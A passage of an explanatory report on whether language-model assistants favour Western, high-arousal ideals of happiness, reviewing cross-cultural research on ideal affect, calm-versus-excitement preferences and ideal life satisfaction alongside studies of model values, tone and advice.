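# Western and high-arousal bias in how language models treat happiness and emotional expression

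## The claim and its parts

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn to produce text from large collections of human writing. Many people now ask these assistants how to live. Some researchers suspect that the replies lean towards a Western idea of a good emotional life, in which energetic pleasures such as excitement matter more than quiet ones such as calm.

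Suppose two people ask an assistant how to have a happier life. One wants excitement, such as new people, a trip, or something to look forward to. The other wants calm, with fewer demands and a quiet mind. Neither says so, because each assumes that is what "happier" means. If the assistant cheerfully tells both to set a bold goal, say yes to more invitations, and celebrate every win, the advice suits the first person but not the second, who may not notice that it answers a different question.

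### Valence and arousal

Psychologists can describe the gap between these two people with a pair of dimensions. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how activated or energetic it is. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, laid the two out like a compass, with pleasure in the east, misery in the west, high arousal in the north and sleepiness in the south. That gives four quadrants:

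- pleasant and energetic: excitement, delight, enthusiasm (high-arousal positive states);
- pleasant and quiet: calm, contentment, serenity (low-arousal positive states);
- unpleasant and energetic: fear, anger, alarm;
- unpleasant and quiet: sadness, gloom, boredom.

To test whether ordinary people think this way, Russell asked 36 students at the University of British Columbia to arrange eight feelings around a circle, with opposites facing each other. Ten of them produced exactly the predicted order, and the median correlation between a student's circle and the predicted one was .80. The students also sorted 28 emotion words into the eight categories, which Russell used to compute an angle for each word. "Excited" was at 48.6 degrees, about halfway between pure pleasure and pure arousal. "Happy" was at 7.8 degrees, close to pure pleasure. For these students, then, "happy" conveyed a lot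 about pleasantness but very little about energy, so two people can both ask for happiness and want different levels of energy.

Researchers can overlook the distinction too. *Positive Affect and Cognitive Restoration* points out that several measures, including a popular questionnaire called the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, concentrate on activated pleasant states. A calm and contented person can score low on "positive affect" when the scale has hardly any items about calm.

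Both dimensions can also be scored in text, which matters here because text is what language models produce. Cho, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China*, used a dictionary that gives more than 20,000 English words a valence score and an arousal score. The score of a post is the average over its words:

arousal of post = Σ (arousal of word × count of word in post) / (total words in post)

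and likewise for valence. They compared 2,191 American Twitter users with the same number of users of Weibo, a Chinese platform, matched for age and gender. The American posts scored higher in arousal, whether the content was pleasant or unpleasant. Among pleasant posts, the coefficients they report imply that arousal climbed about twice as steeply with pleasantness on Twitter (a slope of 0.18) as on Weibo (0.09). One weakness is that the Chinese dictionary is a translation of the English one with the same scores attached. If a Chinese word is milder than its English counterpart, this method cannot pick that up.

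### What "WEIRD" covers

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The label comes from *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), which criticized psychology for drawing conclusions about people in general from studies of one kind of person. It cited a count of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialized countries, home to about 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. Its review of comparative studies, on topics from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning, found that WEIRD subjects were frequently outliers.

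People who borrow the acronym WEIRD often omit two points from that review. Henrich and colleagues warned that their comparisons (industrialized with small-scale societies, Western with non-Western ones, Americans with other Westerners) do not form a single scale from less to more WEIRD. They also excluded personal values, emotional expressiveness and levels of happiness because researchers already expected those to vary. Their review is therefore good evidence that psychology sampled narrowly, but evidence about which feelings Western people want has to come from other work.

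Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects to the label because the world's population does not split neatly into WEIRD people and everyone else. Attitudes to emotion illustrate this. According to *Who Can Buffer Marginalization Risk?*, which deals with Japan and Brazil, East Asian cultures encourage people to value calm over excitement, while Latin American cultures encourage the reverse, because lively displays of good feeling help relationships there. An assistant that always recommended excitement might therefore suit many Brazilians. Western bias and high-arousal bias are separate, and a model could have either one without the other.

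### How developers make an assistant

An assistant begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that to do this well, the model has to learn how a wide range of people talk and behave. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, until the Assistant replies the way they want. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods: hand-picked example conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (a second model learns which answers people prefer, and the assistant is trained to score well with it), and training against a written specification of good behaviour. Training towards answers that human or automated judges prefer is called preference training.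 The result is a default persona, the character and tone an assistant shows when nobody has asked for another.

A cultural bias could enter at any of these points. It could come from the pretraining text, if one culture wrote most of it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) sets out the view that later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many writers' personas, and that its values come from those fragments. Stories may also contribute. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after further training on stories about human characters, models adopted some of the characters' traits in their own replies, including a habit of mentioning crows. The bias could also come from the judges, if they reward a style that is normal where they live.

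Some of it is the developer's choice. Anthropic trains Claude "to respond warmly and empathetically", according to its *persona selection model* page. Developers can also choose quite different characters. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three openly available models to take on 11 personas, including a humorous one, a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. They note that an assistant's character affects both its surface behaviour and its apparent values. That makes it tempting to infer a model's values from its surface behaviour, or the reverse.

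### Four things that could be skewed

The reply to the two people at the start could go wrong in several ways, and discussions of "Western bias" often run them together. They are worth keeping apart:

- Stated values: how a model answers survey questions about matters such as religion, authority or divorce. The usual human benchmark is the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values in many countries.
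- Ideal feelings: which feelings a model rates or describes as the best ones to have. In people, psychologists call this ideal affect and distinguish it from actual affect, the feelings a person does have. How much happiness a model treats as ideal is a related but separate matter.
- Tone: how energetic or emotional the model's own replies sound.
- Advice: what the model recommends that a person do.

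Most discussion of Western bias in language models starts from stated values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation in which the survey answers of five GPT models resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The comparison places the models on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. Neither axis measures a preference for excitement over calm, and someone who is secular and values self-expression can still enjoy calm.

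*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that a model can give a suitable answer to an obvious survey question about culture and then advise people quite differently. The study asked three assistants for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a quarrel over a career, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), and the study compared the scores with survey answers from the same countries. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local answers, but the direction of the difference varied by country and topic. The advice was 0.43 points less individualist for Japanese users, and on whether to challenge a manager it was 0.26 points more deferential than the surveys would predict. The exact sizes are uncertain because each dilemma was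 matched to a single survey question and the two scoring models agreed only moderately (a correlation of .575).

Results for ideal feelings also differ from those for the other measures, and different tests of ideal feelings disagree. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, gave American and Chinese systems tests that psychologists use to compare Americans with East Asians. In pictures of personal success, the systems matched the human pattern. The American image generator produced 113 excited images and 2 calm ones, while the Chinese generator produced 79 excited and 41 calm. The pattern reversed in text, where ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, rated energetic pleasant feelings as more ideal than OpenAI's GPT-4o did (4.65 against 4.00, out of 5). The mismatch is partly between systems, because the image generators are not the models that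 answered in text.

GPT-4o appeared to have a mild preference for excitement in one test and none in another. When asked which of two faces it would rather be, it picked the bigger smile 60% of the time, but when asked to describe its ideal state, it used only about 0.06 high-arousal words per answer. Averaged over the two models, the ratings put calm above excitement whether the prompt was in English (4.93 against 4.52) or Chinese (4.72 against 4.12), which doesn't fit a simple high-arousal bias. Hu and colleagues attribute the high ratings overall to preference training, and describe a "service persona" that rates everything pleasant near the top. That explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because they tested no model from before such training.

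Lu and colleagues compared the internal patterns for different character traits with the pattern for the default assistant in three open models. The closest traits included "calm" and "methodical" in Google's Gemma 2, "pensive" and "earnest" in Alibaba's Qwen 3, and "patient" and "supportive" in Meta's Llama 3.3. None of these traits suggests exuberance. However, the study measured internal activity in fairly old models, and a reader could still find their replies gushing.

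*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for keeping these measures apart. Contreras gave 25 models a 300-item questionnaire about their own habits, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and ran it 30 times on each. Separately, the models answered ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies on the same traits. Across five traits, the average correlation between a model's self-description and the human ratings was .09, close to zero. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as far more guarded. People and automated judges agreed with each other at .51, so the ratings were not just noise.

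Models that described themselves as more engaged and adaptable used, if anything, fewer exclamation marks (a correlation of −.41, with a confidence interval that just includes zero). *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar mismatch within individual models. For several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the matching behaviour in test scenarios. Neither study measured happiness or a preference for excitement, so they do not show that a model's ideal feelings differ from its tone, but they make it unsafe to assume that the two match.

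So a model could answer a survey like a Swede, rate calm above excitement, use exclamation marks throughout its replies and still tell an accountant in Lagos to defer to her manager, all without contradiction. For someone who wants a quieter life, it matters a good deal which part of the model's behavior is biased. A perky tone is at worst irritating, but advice to fill the calendar could make things worse.

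A further question is whether a system that learned what happiness is mostly from one culture's examples would apply that culture's ideal to everyone if it came to influence their welfare. This is a question about extrapolation, which means applying a concept learned from ordinary cases to cases unlike them, where several interpretations of the concept may conflict.

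## The feelings people want in different cultures

Research on the feelings people want grew out of a series of disappointing experiments. *Investigating Culture and Emotion* (Tsai, 2024) describes experiments that compared European Americans with Asian Americans as they watched sad and amusing films, relived emotional episodes or discussed conflicts with their romantic partners. Tsai expected the Asian Americans to react less intensely, especially to unpleasant things. But the groups hardly differed in heart rate, sweating or the feelings they reported. The clearest difference was that European Americans smiled more, even when discussing conflicts.

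Tsai's colleague Brian Knutson pointed out that people often fail to live up to their ideals, so culture might affect what people want to feel more than what they do feel. The two of them developed this idea with Helene Fung into Affect Valuation Theory (Tsai, Knutson and Fung, 2006, in *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*). The theory makes three claims:

- The feelings people want (ideal affect) differ from the feelings they have (actual affect).
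- Culture shapes ideal affect more than actual affect. Temperament, such as how outgoing or anxious someone is, does the opposite.
- Ideal affect influences what people do, from the products they buy to the people they trust.

According to the theory, ideals should differ because cultures encourage different goals. American culture encourages people to change their surroundings to suit themselves, and excitement helps them act. East Asian cultures encourage people to adjust to others, and calm helps them stop and pay attention. Tsai, Miao and colleagues (2007) tested this with a survey and three experiments, and concluded that these goals explain differences in ideals within each culture as well as between Americans and Chinese.

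Children seem to pick up these ideals early. Tsai, Blevins and colleagues (2018), in *Cultural Variation in Social Judgments of Smiles*, recount that best-selling American storybooks showed more open, toothy smiles than Taiwanese ones. In a related experiment, researchers read preschoolers a story in which a mother praised a character for doing things either excitedly or calmly. European American, Asian American and Taiwanese children who heard the excited version all preferred excitement more in a later task. The experiment measured only a short-term effect, but it suggests that ordinary stories can shift which feelings a child prefers.

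### How researchers measure an ideal

The standard questionnaire is the Affect Valuation Index. People rate a list of feelings twice on a scale from 1 to 5, first for how much they have each feeling in a typical week, and then for how much they would ideally like to have it. The average rating for "excited", "enthusiastic" and "elated" gives a score for high-arousal positive states, and the average for "calm", "peaceful" and "relaxed" gives one for low-arousal positive states. Other items cover unpleasant feelings, such as "dull", "sad" and "nervous".

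Raw scores can mislead because people use rating scales differently. Some rate everything high, some stick to the middle, and these habits vary between cultures. Researchers correct for this by comparing each rating with the same person's other ratings, a step called ipsatizing:

corrected rating = (rating − person's average rating) / standard deviation of person's ratings

Suppose one person rates excited 5, calm 5, dull 3 and sad 3, and another rates them 4, 4, 2 and 2. The first person's average is 4 and the second's is 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. After the correction, both have the same scores: +1, +1, −1 and −1.

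The correction makes everyone's ratings average zero, so the corrected ratings can't show that one person wants every feeling more than another does. If one group objects less to feeling dull, its corrected scores for other feelings must be lower on average, so it makes sense to check the raw scores too. Language models' ratings need similar care, because the models that Hu and colleagues tested rated everything pleasant near the top of the scale.

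### Two decades of answers

The best evidence on these ideals is *A Meta-Analytic Review of Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which pooled the individual answers of 31,034 people from 124 data sets, some unpublished, that research teams had collected since 2002. How people felt was only loosely related to how they wanted to feel. The correlation was .44 for energetic pleasant feelings and .28 for quiet ones, so it is hard to predict how calm someone wants to feel from how calm they do feel.

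The cultural comparison covers 10,538 European Americans, 1,939 East Asian Americans and 8,321 East Asians. The table shows the differences between European Americans and East Asians in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. These figures use corrected ratings, but the raw ratings gave a similar pattern.

| Feelings | Difference in ideal | Difference in actual |
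|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, energetic (excited) | 0.32, European Americans higher | 0.08, not significant |
| Pleasant, quiet (calm) | 0.15, European Americans higher | 0.08, East Asians higher |
| Unpleasant, quiet (dull) | 0.51, East Asians higher | 0.18, East Asians higher |
| Unpleasant, energetic (nervous) | 0.22, East Asians higher | 0.04, not significant |
| Pleasant minus unpleasant | 0.48, European Americans higher | 0.13, European Americans higher |

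The ideals differ more than the actual feelings in every row, as the theory predicts. The excitement gap was also consistent across research teams, which matters because Tsai's team had collected half of the data in this comparison. The gap appeared among both students and other adults, and in both published and unpublished data. There was no sign that it had narrowed over time.

Still, 0.32 is a modest difference. If both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would want excitement more than a randomly chosen East Asian would about 59 times out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference. An assistant that guessed a user's ideal from their nationality would often be wrong.

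The largest gap is in how much people want to feel dull, sleepy or sluggish. Both groups rated these feelings well below their own average, but East Asians rejected them less strongly (−0.62, against −0.83 for European Americans). This difference is relevant to how much happiness people consider ideal.

The result for calm contradicts the original prediction. In the 2006 studies, Hong Kong Chinese and East Asian Americans wanted calm more than European Americans did. In the pooled data, European Americans wanted it slightly more than East Asians. This seems to be partly because European Americans have come to want calm more over time. Their ideal level of quiet, pleasant feelings rose by about 0.009 points a year on the five-point scale, or 0.18 points over 20 years, which is nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. The other two groups showed no significant trend. However, the estimate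 for European Americans is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.017), and the test of whether the three trends differ just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .053).

Tsai and colleagues suggest that calm has become more attractive because of stressful events since 2001, or because more Americans have come across meditation. In the same data, European Americans also reported feeling less calm and more nervous or hostile over the years, which fits the first explanation. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

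It is also unclear how much the new ideal affects behaviour. In economic games where players decide how much to entrust to a partner, East Asians gave more to calm-looking partners than to excited ones. European Americans gave equally to both, even though they rated calm as more ideal. They may have done so because American media still show a lot of excitement.

### Differences within the groups

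East Asian groups differ considerably in the feelings they want. South Koreans wanted excitement more than Japanese people did by 0.85 standard deviations, more than twice the gap between European Americans and East Asians as a whole. Chinese and Taiwanese participants fell in between. Tsai and colleagues had expected South Koreans to stand out, partly because Christianity is more common in South Korea and earlier work had linked it to wanting excitement. The samples were uneven, however. According to the meta-analysis's supplemental materials, only 607 participants were South Korean, and about two-thirds of the Chinese group were from Hong Kong.

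East Asian Americans wanted excitement less than European Americans did, but more than East Asians did. For unpleasant feelings, they were similar to European Americans. Their results varied a lot between studies, which is unsurprising because the label covers both the children of recent immigrants and people whose families have lived in the United States for generations.

In all three groups, older people wanted excitement less, by about 0.006 points per year of age. A 50-year age difference therefore corresponds to 0.3 points, roughly the same as the gap between European Americans and East Asians when both are expressed in standard deviations. The data compare people of different ages at one time, so the differences could reflect generation rather than ageing. Wanting calm did not rise with age in any group, and it fell slightly among East Asians and East Asian Americans.

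Women wanted calm more than men did in all three groups. People who rated their own social status higher wanted calm less, perhaps because they were already less tired and stressed. Status had no detectable link with wanting excitement, contrary to what the researchers expected.

### Excited smiles and calm doctors

The feelings people want to have also affect how they judge others. Tsai and colleagues showed European American and Hong Kong Chinese university students faces with excited or calm smiles, and asked how extraverted, agreeable, dominant and competent each person seemed. Compared with the Hong Kong students, the European Americans rated the excited faces as more extraverted and agreeable relative to the calm ones. The difference appeared for white and Asian faces, for men and women, and for photographs and computer-generated images. It did not appear consistently for dominance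 or competence, so the students were not simply rating the expression they liked higher on every trait.

Two further studies tested the smiles in more realistic settings. In one, students judged Facebook profiles, and culture and ideal affect again predicted how extraverted an excited profile seemed. In the other, students evaluated a job applicant, and those who more strongly wanted to feel excited saw an excited applicant as friendlier, which made them more likely to hire the person. A calm smile could therefore hurt an applicant's chances with an American employer without either person noticing.

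Research on doctors is closer to what a chat assistant does because it involves advice. Tsai and colleagues summarise several studies led by Tamara Sims in which people chose between a doctor who promoted a dynamic lifestyle and one who promoted a relaxed one. The more people valued excitement, the more they trusted the excitement-focused doctor, which helped explain their choice, while people who valued calm more were more likely to pick the calm-focused doctor. In a 2018 study, European Americans responded better than Asian Americans to an excitement-focused doctor, relative to a calm-focused one, including by remembering more of the doctor's recommendations. If that carries over to other advisers, an upbeat tone could make the same advice more memorable for some people and less memorable for others. However, these studies used human doctors, and people may expect something different from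 software.

### What people post

Cho and colleagues' comparison of Twitter and Weibo found more energetic language in American posts. This is better evidence about how people express emotion than about which emotions they want to feel. A cheerful post reflects what the writer feels, but also what the writer wants to feel, what the audience likes, and the local display norms, meaning a group's shared expectations about which emotions to show, to whom and how strongly. Tsai's early experiments are a good reason to distinguish what people express from what they feel, since European Americans smiled more than Asian Americans while reporting much the same feelings.

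The details fit a difference in style. Arousal rose with unpleasantness on both platforms, about 1.4 times as steeply on Twitter as on Weibo (slopes of 0.57 and 0.40). For pleasant posts, the slope was about twice as steep on Twitter, so the platforms differ more in how people express good feelings than bad ones. Energetic pleasant posts were often about weekends, birthdays and winning contests on Twitter, and about affection, festivals and celebrities on Weibo. Quiet pleasant posts tended to mention sleep and relaxing routines on Twitter, and family reunions and food on Weibo. Some of the gap in arousal may therefore come from what people write about.

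The two samples also do not represent either country as a whole. The Americans were paid survey participants who agreed to share their accounts. The researchers found the Weibo users by starting with one set of users and following chains of friends outwards. After matching, about two-thirds of the users were women and the average age was 27. The American posts ran up to 2016, and the Chinese posts dated from 2014.

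Evidence on how people express feelings is still important for language models, because models learn from what people write. A model trained on American posts would learn how Americans display good feelings, and those displays could be more energetic than the feelings most Americans want.

### How "Western" is the difference?

The evidence for a Western ideal comes mostly from North America. In the meta-analysis, 56% of participants were in the United States or Canada, 25% were in East Asia, and only about 5% were in Europe. The 208 participants from Africa were all in Ghana. The main comparison includes no Europeans living in Europe. "North American" would be a more accurate label for what these studies measured, though it would still leave out most of the ethnic groups who live there.

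The Gallup World Poll, which surveys nationally representative samples, covers far more of the world. In 2020 it asked people in 116 countries and territories, "Would you rather live an exciting life or a calm life?" In *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony*, a chapter of the 2022 World Happiness Report, Lomas and colleagues report that 74.3% of respondents chose a calm life and 17.4% an exciting one. Most of the rest said both. According to the chapter's appendix, the process that led to the question began at a meeting of 12 scholars in Kyoto, five of them from Japan. The organisers wanted measures that would add to the existing, largely Western ones.

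Crabtree and Lai, in *The World Prefers a Calm Life to an Exciting Life*, give the results by region:

| Region | Calm (%) | Exciting (%) | Calm answers per exciting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asia | 85 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Latin America | 82 | 15 | 5.5 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 15 | 5.1 |
| United States and Canada | 75 | 22 | 3.4 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 73 | 22 | 3.3 |
| Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia | 73 | 23 | 3.2 |
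| Eastern Europe | 71 | 21 | 3.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 70 | 18 | 3.9 |
| Western Europe | 68 | 24 | 2.8 |
| Southeast Asia | 68 | 21 | 3.2 |
| South Asia | 56 | 16 | 3.5 |

In 114 of the 116 places, calm led excitement by at least 15 percentage points. The exceptions were Georgia, where more people chose excitement, and Vietnam, where neither option clearly led. In some places, including Israel and Cambodia (about 46% each), less than half of people chose calm. South Asians were the most likely to want both calm and excitement (24%).

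In these figures, East Asians preferred calm the most, but Southeast Asians gave almost the same answers as Western Europeans, so the preference does not divide neatly into East and West. In *Mental Balance in 116 Nations* (Joshanloo, 2022), an analysis of the same survey, preference for a calm life correlated only weakly with a country's individualism (−.24, across the 63 countries with data). Most other national characteristics, including wealth, also predicted it poorly. Joshanloo concludes that researchers do not yet know much about why the preference varies. Women chose calm more often than men (75.0% against 69.6%), in line with the meta-analysis.

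Latin America is the most awkward case because psychologists describe its cultures as encouraging lively positive feelings, yet 82% of people there chose a calm life. The most likely reason is that wanting a calm life is different from wanting to feel calm. Someone who loves loud parties may still want a life free of crime, debt and sudden upheaval. The World Happiness Report acknowledges that the question is an imperfect proxy for preferences about arousal. The timing could also matter, since most interviews took place in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when excitement may have been less appealing.

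Even so, the Gallup majorities are compatible with the finding that Americans value excitement more than East Asians do, because that finding compares groups rather than each person's preference between calm and excitement. In the table, most people in the United States and Canada chose calm, but they chose it 3.4 times as often as excitement, while East Asians chose it 8.5 times as often.

Among people who chose calm or excitement, rather than both or neither, 89% of East Asians and 77% of North Americans chose calm. In a simple model, each person has a score for how much more they want calm than excitement, and chooses calm whenever the score is above zero. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both regions, the average is about 1.25 standard deviations above zero for East Asians and about 0.75 for North Americans. Both averages are on the calm side, and they differ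 by half a standard deviation.

The meta-analysis, which looked at feelings instead of lives, found the same pattern. Both groups' corrected ideal was higher for calm than for excitement, and the difference was somewhat larger among East Asians (0.92 against 0.53, a difference of 0.39) than among European Americans (0.98 against 0.68, a difference of 0.30).

The two language models that Hu and colleagues tested in English rated calm above excitement by 0.41 points out of 5, the same gap as in the pooled human sample (3.95 against 3.54). A model that rates calm higher could reflect either an American ideal or an East Asian one, and only the size of the gap, measured against people from each place, could help to tell them apart. An assistant that pushed excitement on everyone would go against what most Americans want too.

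## How much happiness people consider ideal

Research on ideal affect mostly deals with the kind of feeling people want, such as calm or excitement. How much happiness they want overall is a separate question, and the differences between countries follow a different pattern. For example, Americans want excitement more than East Asians do, but in one of the largest surveys on the subject, Americans' ideal level of happiness was close to that of the Chinese.

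### A perfect person's life satisfaction

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) argues that aiming for the most happiness possible is mainly a WEIRD habit, and that psychologists have been too quick to treat it as universal. The paper combines a survey of 7,167 people in 41 countries, published in 2000 by the psychologist Ed Diener and others, with a survey of 12,819 people in 49 countries, which Krys's team ran between 2017 and 2019. It puts the total at 61 countries, although its combined analysis includes up to 66.

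Both surveys measured happiness as life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how well their life is going. The questionnaire has five statements, such as "You are satisfied with your life". People rated how well each one described them, and then how much "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with it. The newer survey used a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant that a statement described the person moderately, 7 very well and 9 exactly.

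*Family First* (Krys, Yeung and colleagues, 2023) lists the country averages from the newer survey. Ideal happiness was highest in Germany (7.91) and Iceland (7.90), followed by the Czech Republic (7.71) and Estonia (7.69). It was lowest in Japan (5.32), just below Bhutan (5.37), Australia (5.47) and Nigeria (5.52). In Germany, 86% of participants thought the ideal was to be at least "very happy", while 81.5% in Bhutan placed it below that.

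"Maximization" is a strong word for these results, since only about 15% of all participants gave the highest possible answer and even the German average was more than a point below it.

To test the link with WEIRDness, Krys and colleagues gathered seven national statistics: two measures of individualism (standing in for "Western"), two of schooling, and one each of technological advancement, income per person and democracy. Across the combined data, each correlated with ideal life satisfaction. An overall WEIRDness score correlated with it at .56, which accounts for about a third of the variation in ideal life satisfaction between countries.

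People's own satisfaction doesn't seem to fully explain why WEIRDer countries have higher ideals. Countries with higher actual satisfaction did have higher ideals (correlations of .68 and .83 in the two surveys), perhaps because satisfied people imagine a perfect person who resembles them. But the link between WEIRDness and ideals was still .51 after the researchers adjusted for actual satisfaction. Latin America also counts against this explanation, because its people report being about as happy as northwestern Europeans but set a lower ideal on average. Within the region, Mexico (7.29) and Chile (7.20) were level with Norway (7.18), while Brazil (6.12) and Argentina (6.14) were far below.

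Australia is one of the most WEIRD countries, so its rank of third from the bottom is harder to explain. The United States came between China (6.49) and Italy (6.62). Ideal happiness was high in northern and central Europe, whereas the evidence that Westerners want excitement comes mostly from North America, so "the West" refers to different places in the two bodies of research.

Some of the odd results may come from who took part. *Happiness Meanders* (Krys, Teyssier and colleagues, 2026) reports that local researchers recruited people through academic networks, aiming for about 200 per country. About 83% of the participants were students. The 106 Germans had an average age of 22 and the 340 Australians an average age of 38, so comparing the two countries partly means comparing young students with older adults.

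### Differences between people

Krys and colleagues report that northwestern Europe's ideal is 0.94 points higher than the rest of the world's (7.45 against 6.51). They also report this gap as 1.93 standard deviations, but that figure compares country averages, which vary much less than individuals do. Individual answers within a country typically have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so by that measure the gap is a little over half a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random northwestern European would have a higher ideal than a random person from elsewhere about 65% of the time.

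People also disagreed more in the countries with low averages. The standard deviation was 2.13 in Japan, 2.21 in Australia and 2.24 in Poland, compared with 1.25 in Germany. This is partly because answers near the top of a scale have less room to vary. Even so, Germans mostly agreed that a perfect person would be very satisfied, while Japanese students were too divided for their average to represent a consensus on moderate happiness.

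The question is also ambiguous. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that people could answer it by thinking of either the person they would like to be or the person they feel they ought to be. This could matter a lot in Japan, where being satisfied can conflict with the value of constant self-improvement. A student might think a perfect person is never quite satisfied, but still want to be very happy.

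### The proposed link to climate

Krys and colleagues suggest that high ideals of happiness developed where natural conditions made life relatively easy, because people who spend less effort on staying alive can aim for more than an escape from suffering. The Gulf Stream gives northwestern Europe mild winters, up to 10°C warmer than the average for the same latitude. Paris is further north than Vladivostok, but its coldest month averages about +3°C, compared with −18°C in Vladivostok. The region's long growing season helped to feed people, and the temperate climate limited disease.

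The researchers scored countries on three kinds of natural comfort: a cool climate with steady rain and ice-free waterways, historically few infectious diseases, and a low risk of natural disasters. The combined score correlated with ideal life satisfaction at .53. In a further analysis, comfort predicted WEIRDness, WEIRDness predicted ideals, and comfort had almost no separate effect. This is consistent with natural comfort having produced WEIRD societies, which then came to idealise happiness.

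The evidence for that explanation is weak. Comfort accounts for 74% of the variation in WEIRDness, so the two are hard to separate statistically, and the estimate for the path through WEIRDness is very uncertain (0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.86). Neighbouring countries, such as those in northern Europe, also share religion, trade and political history, so they are not independent tests. Krys and colleagues list religion and politics among the causes still to examine.

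### Moderation when nothing stands in the way

In *How much is enough in a perfect world*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked people what they would choose for themselves instead of asking about a "perfect person". The happiness scale ran from 0 (only sadness, no happiness ever) to 100 (only happiness, no sadness ever). Similar questions covered pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem. People also gave the IQ they would choose and how long they would like to live, with and without a pill that guaranteed eternal youth. An online survey company recruited participants from the general public. After the researchers removed those who failed an attention check, the first study had 2,392 participants in nine places and the second had 5,650 in 27.

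Most people chose ideal levels well below the maximum, with averages mostly between 70 and 80 out of 100. In the first study, more than a third of people chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose happiness with no sadness at all. Only 29% wanted to live forever, even if they could stay young.

Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate answers in places where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism has been the main influence. They call these cultures "holistic" and give three reasons why such traditions may favour moderation:

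- **Contradiction.** Good and bad depend on each other, as in the Chinese idea of yin and yang. A life without sadness would then be incomplete, or would not even make sense.
- **Change.** Good and bad times follow each other, so trying to hold on to a peak is futile.
- **Context.** People see themselves as part of a network of relationships. Wanting the most for oneself can look immature or arrogant.

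As predicted, people in holistic cultures chose lower ideal levels than people elsewhere. Their averages across the five goods were 74.4 in the first study and 71.8 in the second, compared with 80.0 and 78.2 elsewhere. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations in both studies, and it also appeared for happiness alone. National collectivism scores did not predict these ideals.

As with ideal affect, differences in how people use rating scales could distort these results. Krys and colleagues answer a version of this objection by noting that extreme answers are more common in less developed countries than in WEIRD ones. That should raise scores in places like Nigeria, yet northwestern Europe still scored highest. Their answer doesn't rule out distortion in Japan's results, because East Asians tend to avoid extreme answers, which would lower their scores in any survey of this kind.

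Hornsey and colleagues have stronger evidence that the lower ideals in holistic cultures don't just reflect how people there use rating scales. People in these cultures also gave lower answers when there was no scale. Asked how long they would choose to live if they could stay young, they gave a median answer of 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. When the same people used 0-to-100 scales to rate qualities of an ideal society, such as morality and equality, their overall scores were about the same as everyone else's. People in Indonesia and the Philippines, which are Asian and collectivist but not holistic by this definition, had some of the highest ideals. The ideal IQ scores are weaker evidence because the difference nearly disappeared in the second study.

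However, the researchers classified whole countries by their traditions rather than measuring how holistically individuals think, and China (78.7) scored higher than France (74.7) or Sweden (73.6).

### Where the two surveys disagree

The two projects are often cited together as evidence that cultures differ in how much happiness people want. Both found such differences, but their findings agree much less about which cultures want more.

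| Country or territory | Ideal life satisfaction (1–9), Krys and colleagues | Average of five ideals for oneself (0–100), Hornsey and colleagues, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.91 | 72.2 |
| Mexico | 7.29 | 84.4 |
| Canada | 6.68 | 80.0 |
| China | 6.49 | 78.7 |
| Brazil | 6.12 | 82.3 |
| Indonesia | 5.94 | 81.7 |
| South Korea | 5.86 | 64.4 |
| Poland | 5.63 | 72.0 |
| Hong Kong | 5.62 | 69.6 |
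| Australia | 5.47 | 79.6 |
| Japan | 5.32 | 71.1 |

Germany and Japan are at opposite ends of the first column but only about one point out of 100 apart in the second. Across the 17 countries and territories that appear in both surveys, the two sets of averages correlate at about .23. The surveys used different samples, and the second column combines happiness with health, freedom and other goods. Even so, if WEIRD societies in general had an ideal of maximum happiness, Germany and Australia should not switch order when the question changes.

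The ideal levels for Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong are low in both columns, which is fairly good evidence that these places favour moderation. The evidence for a single Western ideal is weaker.

### Happiness that depends on other people

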